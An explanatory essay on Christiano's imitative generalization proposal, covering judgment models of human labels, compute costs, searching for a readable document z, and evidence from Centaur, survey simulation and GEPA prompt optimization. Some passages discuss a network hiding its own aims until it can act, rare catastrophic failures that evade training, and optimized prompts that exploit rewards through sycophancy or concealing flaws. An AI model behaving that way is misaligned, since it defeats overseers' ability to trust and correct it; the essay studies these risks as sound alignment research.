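If assisted people can judge a trillion-word document, one can fairly ask why they need it. This doubt has more than one source, and some replies to it are stronger than others.

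Christiano proposed the scheme to fill a gap in amplification and debate, which had no clear way to draw on knowledge that a network learns from data and nobody can check. The scheme would put that knowledge in z, and amplification or debate would help people evaluate and use it. Barnes's labellers can judge and use either husky guidebook without knowing which is right, because the fit to D provides that information. Similarly, the assistance could be good enough for scoring a document about proteins without already including knowledge of how proteins fold.

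One version of doubly-efficient debate separates the work similarly. One debater proposes a solution that may have been very hard to find, such as a plan for a research project, and the debate only has to establish that it is sound. The proofs count the honest debater's work only after the solution is available. In imitative generalization, the search would find z, and the assisted judges would only have to evaluate it. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the main purpose is to combine the efficiency of gradient descent with something closer to the human prior.

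The scheme isn't logically circular, but it saves work only if evaluating z is much easier than working out what z contains. That seems reasonable for judging how well z fits D, but it is far from clear for judging z's plausibility, since the assistants may have to detect how a million statements interact. Assistants capable of that would be very good at reasoning, so people could ask them directly any question in D* that depends mainly on reasoning. z would then be needed only for knowledge that has to come from data, including the many faint regularities that debaters could otherwise recover only by going through D again.

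A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that it could be circular in a different way. The assistants are neural networks too. If they learn to help people with questions from D and then help with the unfamiliar questions in D*, the final answers depend on how a network happens to extrapolate, which is what z was meant to prevent. Christiano replied that developers should train separate assistants for the two sets, or train one on both together, but never train assistants on D and then just run them on D*. People can supervise the training on D* because they have z to work from.

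That answers the objection but requires more computation. If training one set of assistants took half as much computation as training the direct predictor, training two separate sets would double the total before the search for z began. Joint training might avoid some of the duplication.

The same worry applies to z itself when a second network holds the text and produces passages on request. A passage that matters only for D* might never come up during training, so the network could produce anything for it. Christiano argued that this needn't happen, because the assistants who judge plausibility have a reason to look at every passage. If a passage adds nothing to the predictions on D, they can cite it as evidence that z is needlessly complicated. He added that they wouldn't have to open each passage explicitly, as long as it came up somewhere in the huge tree of possible questions. But a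 debate follows only one path through that tree, so the protection depends on a debater knowing that the passage is there and what is wrong with it, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know.

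## Replacing people with learned models of their judgments

Even if amplification and debate worked perfectly, assisted people could answer only a tiny fraction of the queries in a long search. Imitative generalization therefore trains judgment models, which are networks that predict how a person, with or without assistance, would answer a plausibility or prediction query.

The scheme needs a model to answer prediction queries, but each candidate document needs only one plausibility judgment, and Christiano thought it might be fine to ask people for every one. At ten minutes each, judging a thousand candidates would take 167 hours. Judging a million would take 83 working years, so a search of that size needs a plausibility model too.

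### The training loop

Barnes describes the procedure in an appendix to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. For the dog photographs, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Developers draw a few thousand photographs from D and pair each one with the current guidebook or a variant of it.
2. People look at a photograph, a guidebook and two breed names, and pick the name that fits better if the guidebook is right. They also compare pairs of guidebooks and pick the more plausible one.
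3. Developers train the two judgment models on these choices.
4. The search scores new guidebooks by querying the models, without asking anybody.
5. As the search moves to new guidebooks, people label examples that use them, developers retrain both models, and the search continues.

A common way to turn comparisons into numbers is to have the network give every option a score s and train it so that

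P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If two people in three prefer A to B, training pushes their scores 0.69 apart, which is the natural logarithm of two-to-one odds. Differences between scores can then stand in for differences in log probability if people's choices reflect the odds, but they don't do so reliably when one option is much more likely than the other.

In practice, Barnes expects both models to share weights with the network that later answers the questions in D*.

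The judgment models don't have to be accurate for every possible document. If the search improves z in small steps, each step depends only on whether a variant is better than the current z. A prediction model that overrates all the nearby guidebooks by the same amount still ranks them correctly. It can also be useless on documents about proteins, as long as the search isn't considering any documents like those.

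But the neighbourhood changes as z changes. Suppose all the labels so far concern guidebooks that describe dogs, and the search then reaches one whose instructions are to copy the output of a big neural network. People would find it implausible, but the plausibility model was not trained on their reactions to such documents, so its score depends on how it happens to extrapolate. The search is also likely to end up at documents that the model scores too highly, because they look like improvements. Developers therefore need to collect new labels as the search moves to new kinds of documents.

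Suppose people supply 10,000 prediction labels in each of 100 rounds, at one minute per label. The million labels would take 8.3 working years and cost about $333,000 at $20 an hour. If z is the simplified tree, where each query takes 40 minutes, the same number of labels would take 333 working years and cost about $13 million, which a large developer could still afford.

### What the machines cost

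Using networks in place of people saves wages but requires computation. By a common rule of thumb, training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about two. The calculations below use this rule with invented sizes for D and z.

Suppose the direct predictor has N parameters and trains once on a billion examples of 100 tokens each. Its training run takes

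6 × N × 100 billion operations

A judgment model of the same size has to read z as well as x. Scoring T candidates on all of D takes

2 × N × T × 1 billion × (tokens in x + tokens in z) operations

If z is only a few pages long, say 5,000 tokens, scoring a single candidate takes 17 times as much computation as training the direct predictor, and nearly all of that computation is spent reading z a billion times.

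Developers can avoid most of that computation by caching z, so that the network processes the document once and reuses the stored intermediate results for every example. They can also score each candidate on a random sample of D. The table lists the compute required, measured in training runs of the direct predictor.

| How the model scores candidates | 1 candidate | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
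| All of D, rereading z each time | 17 | 17,000 |
| All of D, with z cached | 0.33 | 333 |
| 10,000 examples, rereading z each time | 0.00017 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 examples, with z cached | 0.0000034 | 0.0034 |

With both savings, scoring a thousand candidates takes about 0.3 per cent of the compute of a training run, which easily meets ARC's definition of a competitive method. A million candidates would take as much compute as 3.4 training runs, which is too much to meet it. Samples can't separate documents that fit D almost equally well, so developers might use them only to discard poor candidates and then score the best few on all of D. But scoring just three candidates on all of D takes as much compute as training the direct predictor.

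Caching works best when z is short. The rule of thumb leaves out the compute needed to look back at the stored text, which grows with the text's length. In a typical network with 100 billion parameters, this adds less than a tenth to the compute when z has 5,000 tokens, but beyond roughly 60,000 tokens it takes more compute than everything else. No network could hold a trillion words this way. If the prediction model consulted the simplified tree as a person does, it would read about 14,000 tokens per query, and scoring one candidate on all of D without caching would take as much compute as 47 training runs. Christiano would instead give the model a compact code that stands for z. The model would then not have to read z, but it would have to learn what people would conclude from a text it never sees.

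Training the judgment models on a million labels, each with a 5,000-token z, takes about 5 per cent of the compute used to train the direct predictor. This assumes that developers start from a pretrained language model. If they have to train one for the purpose, that compute counts as well.

A judgment model might also be much smaller than the direct predictor. Since z supplies the knowledge from D, the model only has to reason from z as a person would. A model a tenth of the predictor's size would divide every figure in the table by ten, but nobody has shown how small the model could be.

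### What training on the same distribution guarantees

Christiano described the final network as one whose generalization comes entirely from human beliefs, because people have already applied what they learned from D to D*. He later explained that he meant only generalization from one distribution to another. One reader pointed out that two networks with different designs, trained on the same human labels, would still give slightly different answers, and that those differences don't come from human beliefs. Christiano also expected the network to be as vulnerable as other image classifiers to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. As with any deployed system, the questions it receives in use also drift away from the ones people sampled.

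Even this guarantee doesn't hold during the search, because z keeps changing. Until new labels arrive, a model is judging some documents that differ slightly from those it trained on. The training questions and the remaining questions come from the same pool only after the search has settled on z*.

Even then, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Christiano to imagine a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell which stage it is in, but it could give a catastrophic answer at random with a probability of 1 in 10N. The chance that it gets through training without doing so is

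(1 − 1/10N)^N ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

and the chance that it does so at least once afterwards is

1 − (1 − 1/10N)^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Christiano agreed that something else has to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He thought this might be a generalized form of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the network fail and train it on those. He defended imitative generalization by arguing that people need the knowledge in z to tell a good answer from a bad one, and that looking for failures would be pointless if they couldn't recognise them.

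Rare failures may still be very hard to find. If people check 10,000 random answers and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent, which could still mean nearly 3,000 failures in ten million answers. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million checks, or 25 working years at one minute per check. Adversarial training can need far fewer checks, but only if developers can produce the kind of input that triggers the failure.

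A network might also have aims of its own and match human answers only until it had a good opportunity to act on them. Its accuracy on a sample would look the same as an honest imitator's. One reader of Christiano's proposal asked how anyone could learn a trustworthy prior by training a network that might already have such aims. The reader could think of only two hopes, that the network would be too weak to hide its aims or that developers could inspect it well enough to find them. Christiano considered hidden aims a real problem, but separate from the one his proposal addresses. Separating the two problems is reasonable, but imitative generalization uses several learned models of human judgment, and each would need protection against hidden aims.

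### Models fitted to human answers

All of this assumes that a network can learn to predict human judgments. Barnes acknowledges that a model may not be capable enough, even with plenty of examples. In that case, the model's limitations would partly determine the result.

The experiment closest in structure to imitative generalization is a small one in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023). It modelled how people work out a hidden rule, such as "green triangles", from groups of coloured shapes. A language model proposed about 100 rules in English for each group. The system then weighted each rule by a prior and by how well it fitted the examples, much as imitative generalization scores a document.

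Ellis fitted the prior to the answers of 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 such rules. Nobody had to rate how plausible a rule was, because the fitting procedure inferred this from the shapes people picked. The fitted system had only around 400 parameters and took at most about an hour to train on a laptop. It explained 81 per cent of the variation in answers that Ellis had held back. Fitting the prior to people was critical because an unmodified language model's prior was too sensitive to how a rule was worded.

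The held-back answers came from other people learning the same rules from different examples. Ellis also tested the system on two new rules, which 16 people tried to learn. The system correctly predicted that people would learn both, though for one it predicted they would need four groups of shapes when they needed three.

This is encouraging for judging the plausibility of single sentences. But the fitted prior takes a weighted sum of 384 features of a sentence, and Ellis considers it unclear whether the approach can scale to complex systems of rules. Even if it scored every sentence in z correctly, it could not detect that two of them contradict each other.

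A general-purpose model may already share some of people's prior expectations. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live, then picked a new age at random below the predicted lifespan and asked again. After enough repetitions, the starting age no longer affects the answers, which reflect the model's prior expectations. These broadly resembled people's for quantities such as lifespans and the strength of causes. Developers might therefore need fewer labels, at least for beliefs about one or two numbers.

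#### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the largest attempt to model human choices. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, trained further on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. Most of the experiments involved learning and decision-making tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. The extra training took about five days on one processor and increased the number of parameters by only 0.15 per cent.

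On people who weren't in the training data, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur also did better than Llama in a logical reasoning experiment, although its training included no experiments of that kind.

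Imitative generalization needs predictions like these, but they must also change correctly when z changes. In the husky case, the wrong guidebook wins if the prediction model favours it by slightly more than 0.0138 per photograph. The extra training improved Centaur's predictions by ten times that amount per choice, but even an improvement of that size is little evidence about whether the remaining errors are small enough.

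Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the instructions, using the four tasks on which it had performed best. They removed the instructions in one condition and replaced them with an order to always output the letter J in another. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. It did better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

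This would be a serious fault in imitative generalization because z serves as the instructions. A prediction model that largely ignored z could be accurate on average and still give nearly the same answer under the sensible and snowy guidebooks, but the search depends on the difference between those answers. Barnes's procedure offers some protection because people label examples under several versions of z. Developers could strengthen that protection by asking people about the same photograph under guidebooks that disagree.

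Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a different weakness in Centaur. In one task, one slot machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and these rates swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted each next choice well when it could see the earlier ones, which a standard model of human learning had generated. When it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs never adapted. A rule that repeats the last choice fails in the same way, because it predicts nearly every turn correctly but can't produce the switch.

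Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like results when Centaur ran on its own choices, including in a task where Namazova and colleagues found that it diverged from people. The two groups measured different aspects of its behaviour in that task. A single prediction query resembles the test on which Centaur did well. Amplification is more like the harder test, where Centaur ran on its own choices, because models' answers to subquestions feed into further questions and small departures from human judgment can build up.

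Some critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition. This objection matters less here, since imitative generalization needs only the answers people would give. But if a model reaches those answers differently from people, there is less reason to expect it to keep matching them on unfamiliar documents. *Science* (2025) reported that critics also pointed to Centaur's superhuman performance, including its ability to recall far more digits than any person could. A judgment model with such a memory might rate a long document as much easier to use than people would find it.

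### Simulated respondents and model judges

Recent tests with surveys suggest that telling a language model to answer as a person would is a poor substitute for collecting human labels. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) gave four models demographic descriptions of real respondents and had them predict those people's answers to two large surveys of attitudes and values. None of the models predicted individual answers better than the strongest of several simpler statistical methods fitted to human data. This is a reason to collect labels, since fitting a simple method to real answers worked at least as well as prompting a much larger model.

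More information about people helps models predict their answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models between 20 and 80 per cent of the known human answers and had them predict the rest. The models generally did better than methods that relied only on how similar two questions were in meaning, but on one dataset those methods matched them when only 20 per cent of the answers were known. The models may therefore be relying partly on similarity between questions rather than on an understanding of people, and that similarity would be little use for telling apart two husky entries that differ by a few words.

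Matching people's answers to individual questions also doesn't guarantee matching the correlations between those answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports models whose answers agreed well with survey data on average but were correlated differently across questions. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found a better match. Models that had seen real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire simulated those people's answers to another, and Lee compared the resulting correlations with those in a panel of 2,058 people. Across 139 pairs of measures, the simulated correlations correlated with the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73. The models mostly got the direction of a relationship right but were less accurate about its strength. The plausibility of a whole document depends on the strength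 of thousands of such relationships.

Judging z is more like rating a piece of text than answering a survey, and models sometimes agree with people's ratings of text about as often as people agree with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 per cent of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that in the same earlier work, people agreed with each other about 81 per cent of the time when neither called a tie.

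Agreement can be much lower on specialised material. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three models rate legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's ratings correlated with the average human rating at only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the models followed a shared pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

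That conclusion may be a little harsh, because the average of three people who barely agree is a very noisy target. By a rough standard correction, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with it. But the noise is also a problem for imitative generalization, because if people disagree this much about a short legal analysis, a plausibility model needs many labels per document to learn their average view. That average may also not be the prior anyone wants.

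*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, provides the most direct evidence on the need for fresh labels. It tested whether model judges could replace human graders, with 0.5 as the passing score. One judge scored 0.60 on answers written by people but zero on answers written by language models, measured against the same expert's grades. Machines would also write most of the documents in a search for z. A plausibility model trained on human writing could therefore look reliable before the search and become unreliable once it begins, and developers would notice only if people kept rating the documents the search produced.

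None of these tests used a document anywhere near a trillion words long. Ellis's rules are single sentences, and the longest transcripts in Centaur's training data have about 33,000 tokens, making them roughly 40 million times shorter than such a document. In each case, researchers could compare the model with people who had read everything it was judging. For a z that nobody can read, they could compare it only with people who used amplification or debate. Even if the model reproduced those people's verdicts perfectly, developers wouldn't know whether someone who had read and understood the whole document would agree.

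## Searching for the best document

Even a perfect judgment model can only score documents, so something else has to find good ones. The direct predictor avoids this search because gradient descent improves all its weights at once, using only about three times the computation of running the network on the same examples.

Text can't be changed in tiny steps, because there are no words partway between "snow" and "fur". The simplest alternative is to change one word, score the new document for plausibility and on examples from D, and keep the change if the total rises. A 5,000-word guidebook written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million variants that differ by one word. Suppose we ignore the work of judging plausibility, and the prediction model scores each variant on only 10,000 examples, with the text cached. Trying every variant to improve a single word would still take as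 much computation as about 170 training runs of the direct predictor.

Many useful changes also involve several words at once. Turning the snowy husky entry into the wolf-like one means replacing the whole description, and a version halfway between them may be worse than either. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck at the snowy entry.

The prediction model is a network, so its gradient can offer some guidance by indicating which substitutions would raise its output. But the resulting text may be unreadable. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, mention a method of this kind, called GCG, that can control a language model with random-looking strings. Such a string might raise the prediction model's score without helping a person identify dogs.

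### Learning from people's suggestions

Christiano expected that searching over long texts might be extremely difficult, so he first proposed having people guide the search by writing candidate documents or suggesting changes to the current one. Someone reading the snowy guidebook might replace the husky entry with a description of the coat and ears. Someone who knows how photo collections are put together might add that the huskies in this one usually stand on snow. Each suggestion changes many words at once and produces a document that makes sense, so the search can skip the many variants that nobody would take seriously.

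At ten minutes per suggestion, one person would need about ten months to make 10,000 and 83 working years to make a million. Christiano therefore proposed training a generative model to imitate people's suggestions. The model could produce more using only the compute needed to run it.

Drawing suggestions from this model and scoring them is still trial and error. Christiano's next step was to search the model's latent space. A generative model can turn a list of numbers, or code, into text, and nearby codes usually give similar texts. If the judgment models take the code as input instead of the text, a computer can calculate how to adjust every number in it to raise the total, much as gradient descent adjusts weights. The gradual series of statements from huskies to tomatoes, which makes a document's plausibility hard to score, therefore helps the search.

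The series isn't always gradual, though. One small step can turn a sentence into its opposite, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, so a search could suddenly reverse an important claim in the guidebook.

The plan depends on Christiano's hopes that learning to imitate people's suggestions would be easy compared with the rest of the optimization, and that searching the codes would be strictly easier than the corresponding search over neural networks. He found both quite plausible but didn't estimate how hard the learning or the search would be.

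The second hope seems reasonable for dogs. People can imagine roughly what a good breed guide would contain, so the codes can leave out most of the strange rules that a network might learn. For protein folding, people don't know what kind of document they are looking for. A model that imitates their suggestions may have no code for the right one, in which case a better search among its codes wouldn't help.

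### Producing a huge document from a short code

A trillion-word document is too long for anyone to propose a new version by writing it out. The search has to work instead with a second network, which Christiano called Mz, that produces any requested part of the text.

If every candidate document had its own generator, the prediction model would have to take a whole network as input, which Christiano thought would take too much computation. He therefore proposed one generator for all the documents, with a short code to select among them. He wrote it as Mz(·, z), where the dot is the request and the second z is the code, not the document. Changing the code changes the whole library the generator would produce.

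The generator would learn from people with AI assistance, who can propose documents that no person could put together alone. Christiano suggested training it by amplification to imitate this superhuman exploration, and described this as an open machine learning problem. The objective is still to find the document with the highest total, but the search now optimizes only the code from which the generator produces the document. People can't read the code, but they can ask the generator for any passage of the document.

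Christiano argued that z would necessarily remain readable, at least to people with AI assistance, because its only purpose is to help them make predictions. This argument holds only to the extent that the prediction model matches people. Since the model receives the code, not the text, the search could find a code that makes it output the right breed even though the corresponding guidebook contains nothing useful about that breed. Only new human labels for codes near that one would reveal the mismatch.

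A short code also limits how much the scheme can learn. In Christiano's plan, the generator learns from people's proposals and the judgment models learn from people's answers, so anything the scheme learns only from D has to come through the choice of code. A code of 10,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 20 kilobytes, about as much as 3,000 words of plain text. A direct predictor with 100 billion weights of the same precision can hold ten million times as much.

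The predictor may need only a short code when D can be summed up briefly. If D records the movements of planets, the code might only have to select the right laws of motion. But if D supports millions of faint regularities about proteins, the code has to specify which of them are true. Developers could retrain the generator on documents similar to the current winner and search again, so that each round adds more knowledge. But then the generator's weights would also store lessons from D, and the search would be much closer in size to training a large network.

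### When the document becomes a network

Christiano later thought that z would have to mirror the structure of the direct predictor, which leaves little room for a separate generator. Irving similarly thought z would probably end up as the weights of a network. In that case, the finished system would have no separate document and would produce statements only when somebody asked for them.

This would greatly reduce the computation needed for the search. Weights can change by tiny amounts, so developers could use gradient descent instead of inventing an efficient way to search through text. They might even start from a trained direct predictor and adjust it. The extra computation could then be small, provided the plausibility score also took little computation and adjusting the network didn't take long.

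However, human evaluation would become harder. A person can see what is wrong with a guidebook that defines a husky as a picture with a lot of snow, but the same rule would be harder to spot if it were spread over thousands of weights. Christiano temporarily set this problem aside by imagining a person with plenty of time to study a z as large as the network. He expected adapting the method to people with limited time to be straightforward.

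That seems optimistic, because just glancing at every weight would take thousands of working years, and you can't tell what a weight does by looking at its value. The adaptation would presumably rely on amplification or debate, and there is no established way to score a large z with either, even one made of ordinary sentences.

Written notes on the network, as Barnes suggested, would reduce the work. If a network has a million features and each has a note that takes one minute to check, checking them all once would take about 8.3 working years. But gradient descent keeps changing the features, so a note that was right early in training may be wrong later. Checking every note at 100 points during training would take 833 working years and cost about $33 million at $20 an hour.

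A large developer could pay that, or avoid most of it by checking the notes only once, after training. The procedure would then closely resemble microscope AI, Chris Olah's idea that people could train a network, use interpretability tools to see what it has learned, and apply that knowledge themselves. In a passage quoted in *notes on learning the prior*, Barnes describes imitative generalization as searching directly for an object people can understand, instead of extracting one from a finished network. The essay raises the question of whether the two ideas would be the same if z were the weights.

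If people in the husky case read the notes only after training, they may discover that the network recognises snow, but their expectations will not have influenced which rule it learned. They would have to retrain it or correct it by hand. Imitative generalization is supposed to favour the wolf-like rule during training, so it needs a plausibility score while the weights are still changing. Checking notes one at a time wouldn't provide that score, just as judging single statements doesn't provide one for a whole text.

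Irving described Christiano's hope as having amplification or debate contain a precise "homomorphic image" of the structure the network uses. Every important step in the network's calculation would then have a counterpart in an argument people could follow. Irving thought this would be great if it were practical, but doubted that it was. If it isn't, the system would need some way to set aside questions people can't resolve and report that it is uncertain about them. He hoped enough questions would remain answerable for this to be acceptable. But the safer system would perform worse than the direct predictor on any set-aside questions that the predictor answers accurately.

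### Text search measured against weight training

Researchers have recently measured how well searching for text compares with adjusting weights, but for prompt optimization rather than imitative generalization. Prompt optimization improves a language model's instructions while leaving its weights unchanged. The prompt has a role similar to z's, but nobody scores the prompt's plausibility.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one, tries it on three training examples and shows the mistakes to a language model, which rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. As in Christiano's imitated exploration, a model trained on human writing suggests whole changes that make sense, but GEPA doesn't search a latent space.

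GEPA also preserves different approaches by choosing which prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation example. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the prompt with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task, where a run is one attempt at one example.

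| Task | Original score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several Wikipedia pages | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding the pages needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA, getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
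| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on every task except AIME-2025, with an average score of 54.9 against 48.9, and needed about a sixth as many runs. Optimizing prompts for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, cost $86.

GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates. By the time it found its best prompt, it had learned from only 79 to 737 runs per task. On HotpotQA, which had 300 validation examples, the entire budget was enough to score at most 22 candidates on the full validation set. This is encouraging for imitative generalization because it suggests that a search over few candidates can be worthwhile if the proposer is good. But scoring took up most of the runs even with 300 examples, and D may have a billion.

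*p1* (2026) reports that the success of prompt optimization depends on how the reward varies, and that training on only the most informative examples can improve it. Selecting examples from D in a similar way could reduce the work of scoring, though it would be less effective for faint regularities.

GEPA's feedback also contains much more information than a score. On HotpotQA, it lists the documents the system still has to find. The language model used this feedback to expand a one-line prompt into detailed advice on what to search for next. In one example, the system has found the population of a small parish but the question is about a wider region, so the prompt's advice is to search for the region. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that good results from few runs may come from richer feedback or a task that suits prompts. It also cites a comparison in which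 GRPO did better on some tasks. GEPA's lead over GRPO therefore doesn't show that searching text is better in general.

#### Where weights still do better

GRPO's budget of 24,000 runs was fairly small, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects used up to hundreds of thousands. GEPA's lead author later co-wrote a paper less favourable to prompts, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026). It states that changing the context alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. The team alternated between GEPA and reinforcement learning, then tested the resulting prompts and weights separately.

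On a harder version of HoVer, the trained weights alone scored 11.6 per cent, the evolved prompts alone 10.6 per cent, and the two together 21.2 per cent. On a set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, and almost all of the gain came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues consider this consistent with their starting model's weaker instruction-following, so the mathematics result may depend as much on that model as on the subject.

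Imitative generalization can't divide the learning in this way, because everything learned from D has to go into z. If z is text, it would lose a gain like the one in mathematics unless someone could put that gain into words. If z is a network, it could keep the gain, but people would have to judge the weights that produced it.

Biddulph and Carroll tested GEPA on three tasks with rewards that a model could exploit. In one, half the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users. In the third, a model built chains of words and had to criticise its own work, but could lose points for admitting flaws. On two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that prompt search may miss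 strategies because it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones, and that some strategies may be hard to express in words.

Showing GEPA examples of answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning partly closed the gap, even without that model's written reasoning. A direct predictor's answers could guide the search for z in the same way, by showing the proposer what the current document fails to explain. But training the predictor would take as many resources as the whole unaligned benchmark, so the search and all the judgment models would have to fit within the small overhead in ARC's definition.

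#### Why prompts are the easier case

The texts in these experiments are much shorter than the larger versions of z. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviews another's use of software tools, and GEPA lengthened the reviewer's instructions from 358 to 1,599 tokens. Accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.5 per cent on one part of the test and from 87.6 to 90.4 per cent on another. A trillion-word z would be hundreds of millions of times longer than those instructions.

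A prompt also has to supply less knowledge than z. Agrawal and colleagues used at most 150 training examples on most tasks, and the language model could already read, search and calculate, so its prompt mainly needed instructions for using those abilities. A competitive z has to contain whatever a direct predictor would learn from all of D, including knowledge that neither people nor their assistants had before.

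The scoring was also easier, because the experiments compared answers with known results or used an automatic grader. The search never had to wait for people or depend on a model of their judgment. Most of the test questions also resembled the training questions, except in IFBench, whose test deliberately used new kinds of instruction. On IFBench, GEPA gained only 1.7 points with Qwen3 8B, and a variant that merged successful prompts fell 8.7 points below the original. But with GPT-4.1 Mini, the two versions gained 4.9 and 8.2 points. These results don't show whether optimized text carries over reliably to new kinds of question, as z has to do in D*.

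Finally, z has to inform people, whereas a prompt only has to influence a language model. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for distracting additions to a mathematics prompt. A few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its answers with a placeholder instead of a number. A person would probably have ignored the trivia. A prediction model with similar weaknesses could score a document well or badly for reasons unrelated to what people would learn from it.

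Ordinary optimized prompts seem to depend less on such quirks. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Both are language models, though, so this is weak evidence about whether the same text would help a person.

A strong search may also find documents that merely look plausible, because it is rewarded for people's approval and not for truth. Biddulph and Carroll saw a mild version of this problem when they used a language model to remove reward-exploiting instructions from optimized prompts. In a few cases, the remaining text still indirectly led the model to exploit the reward.
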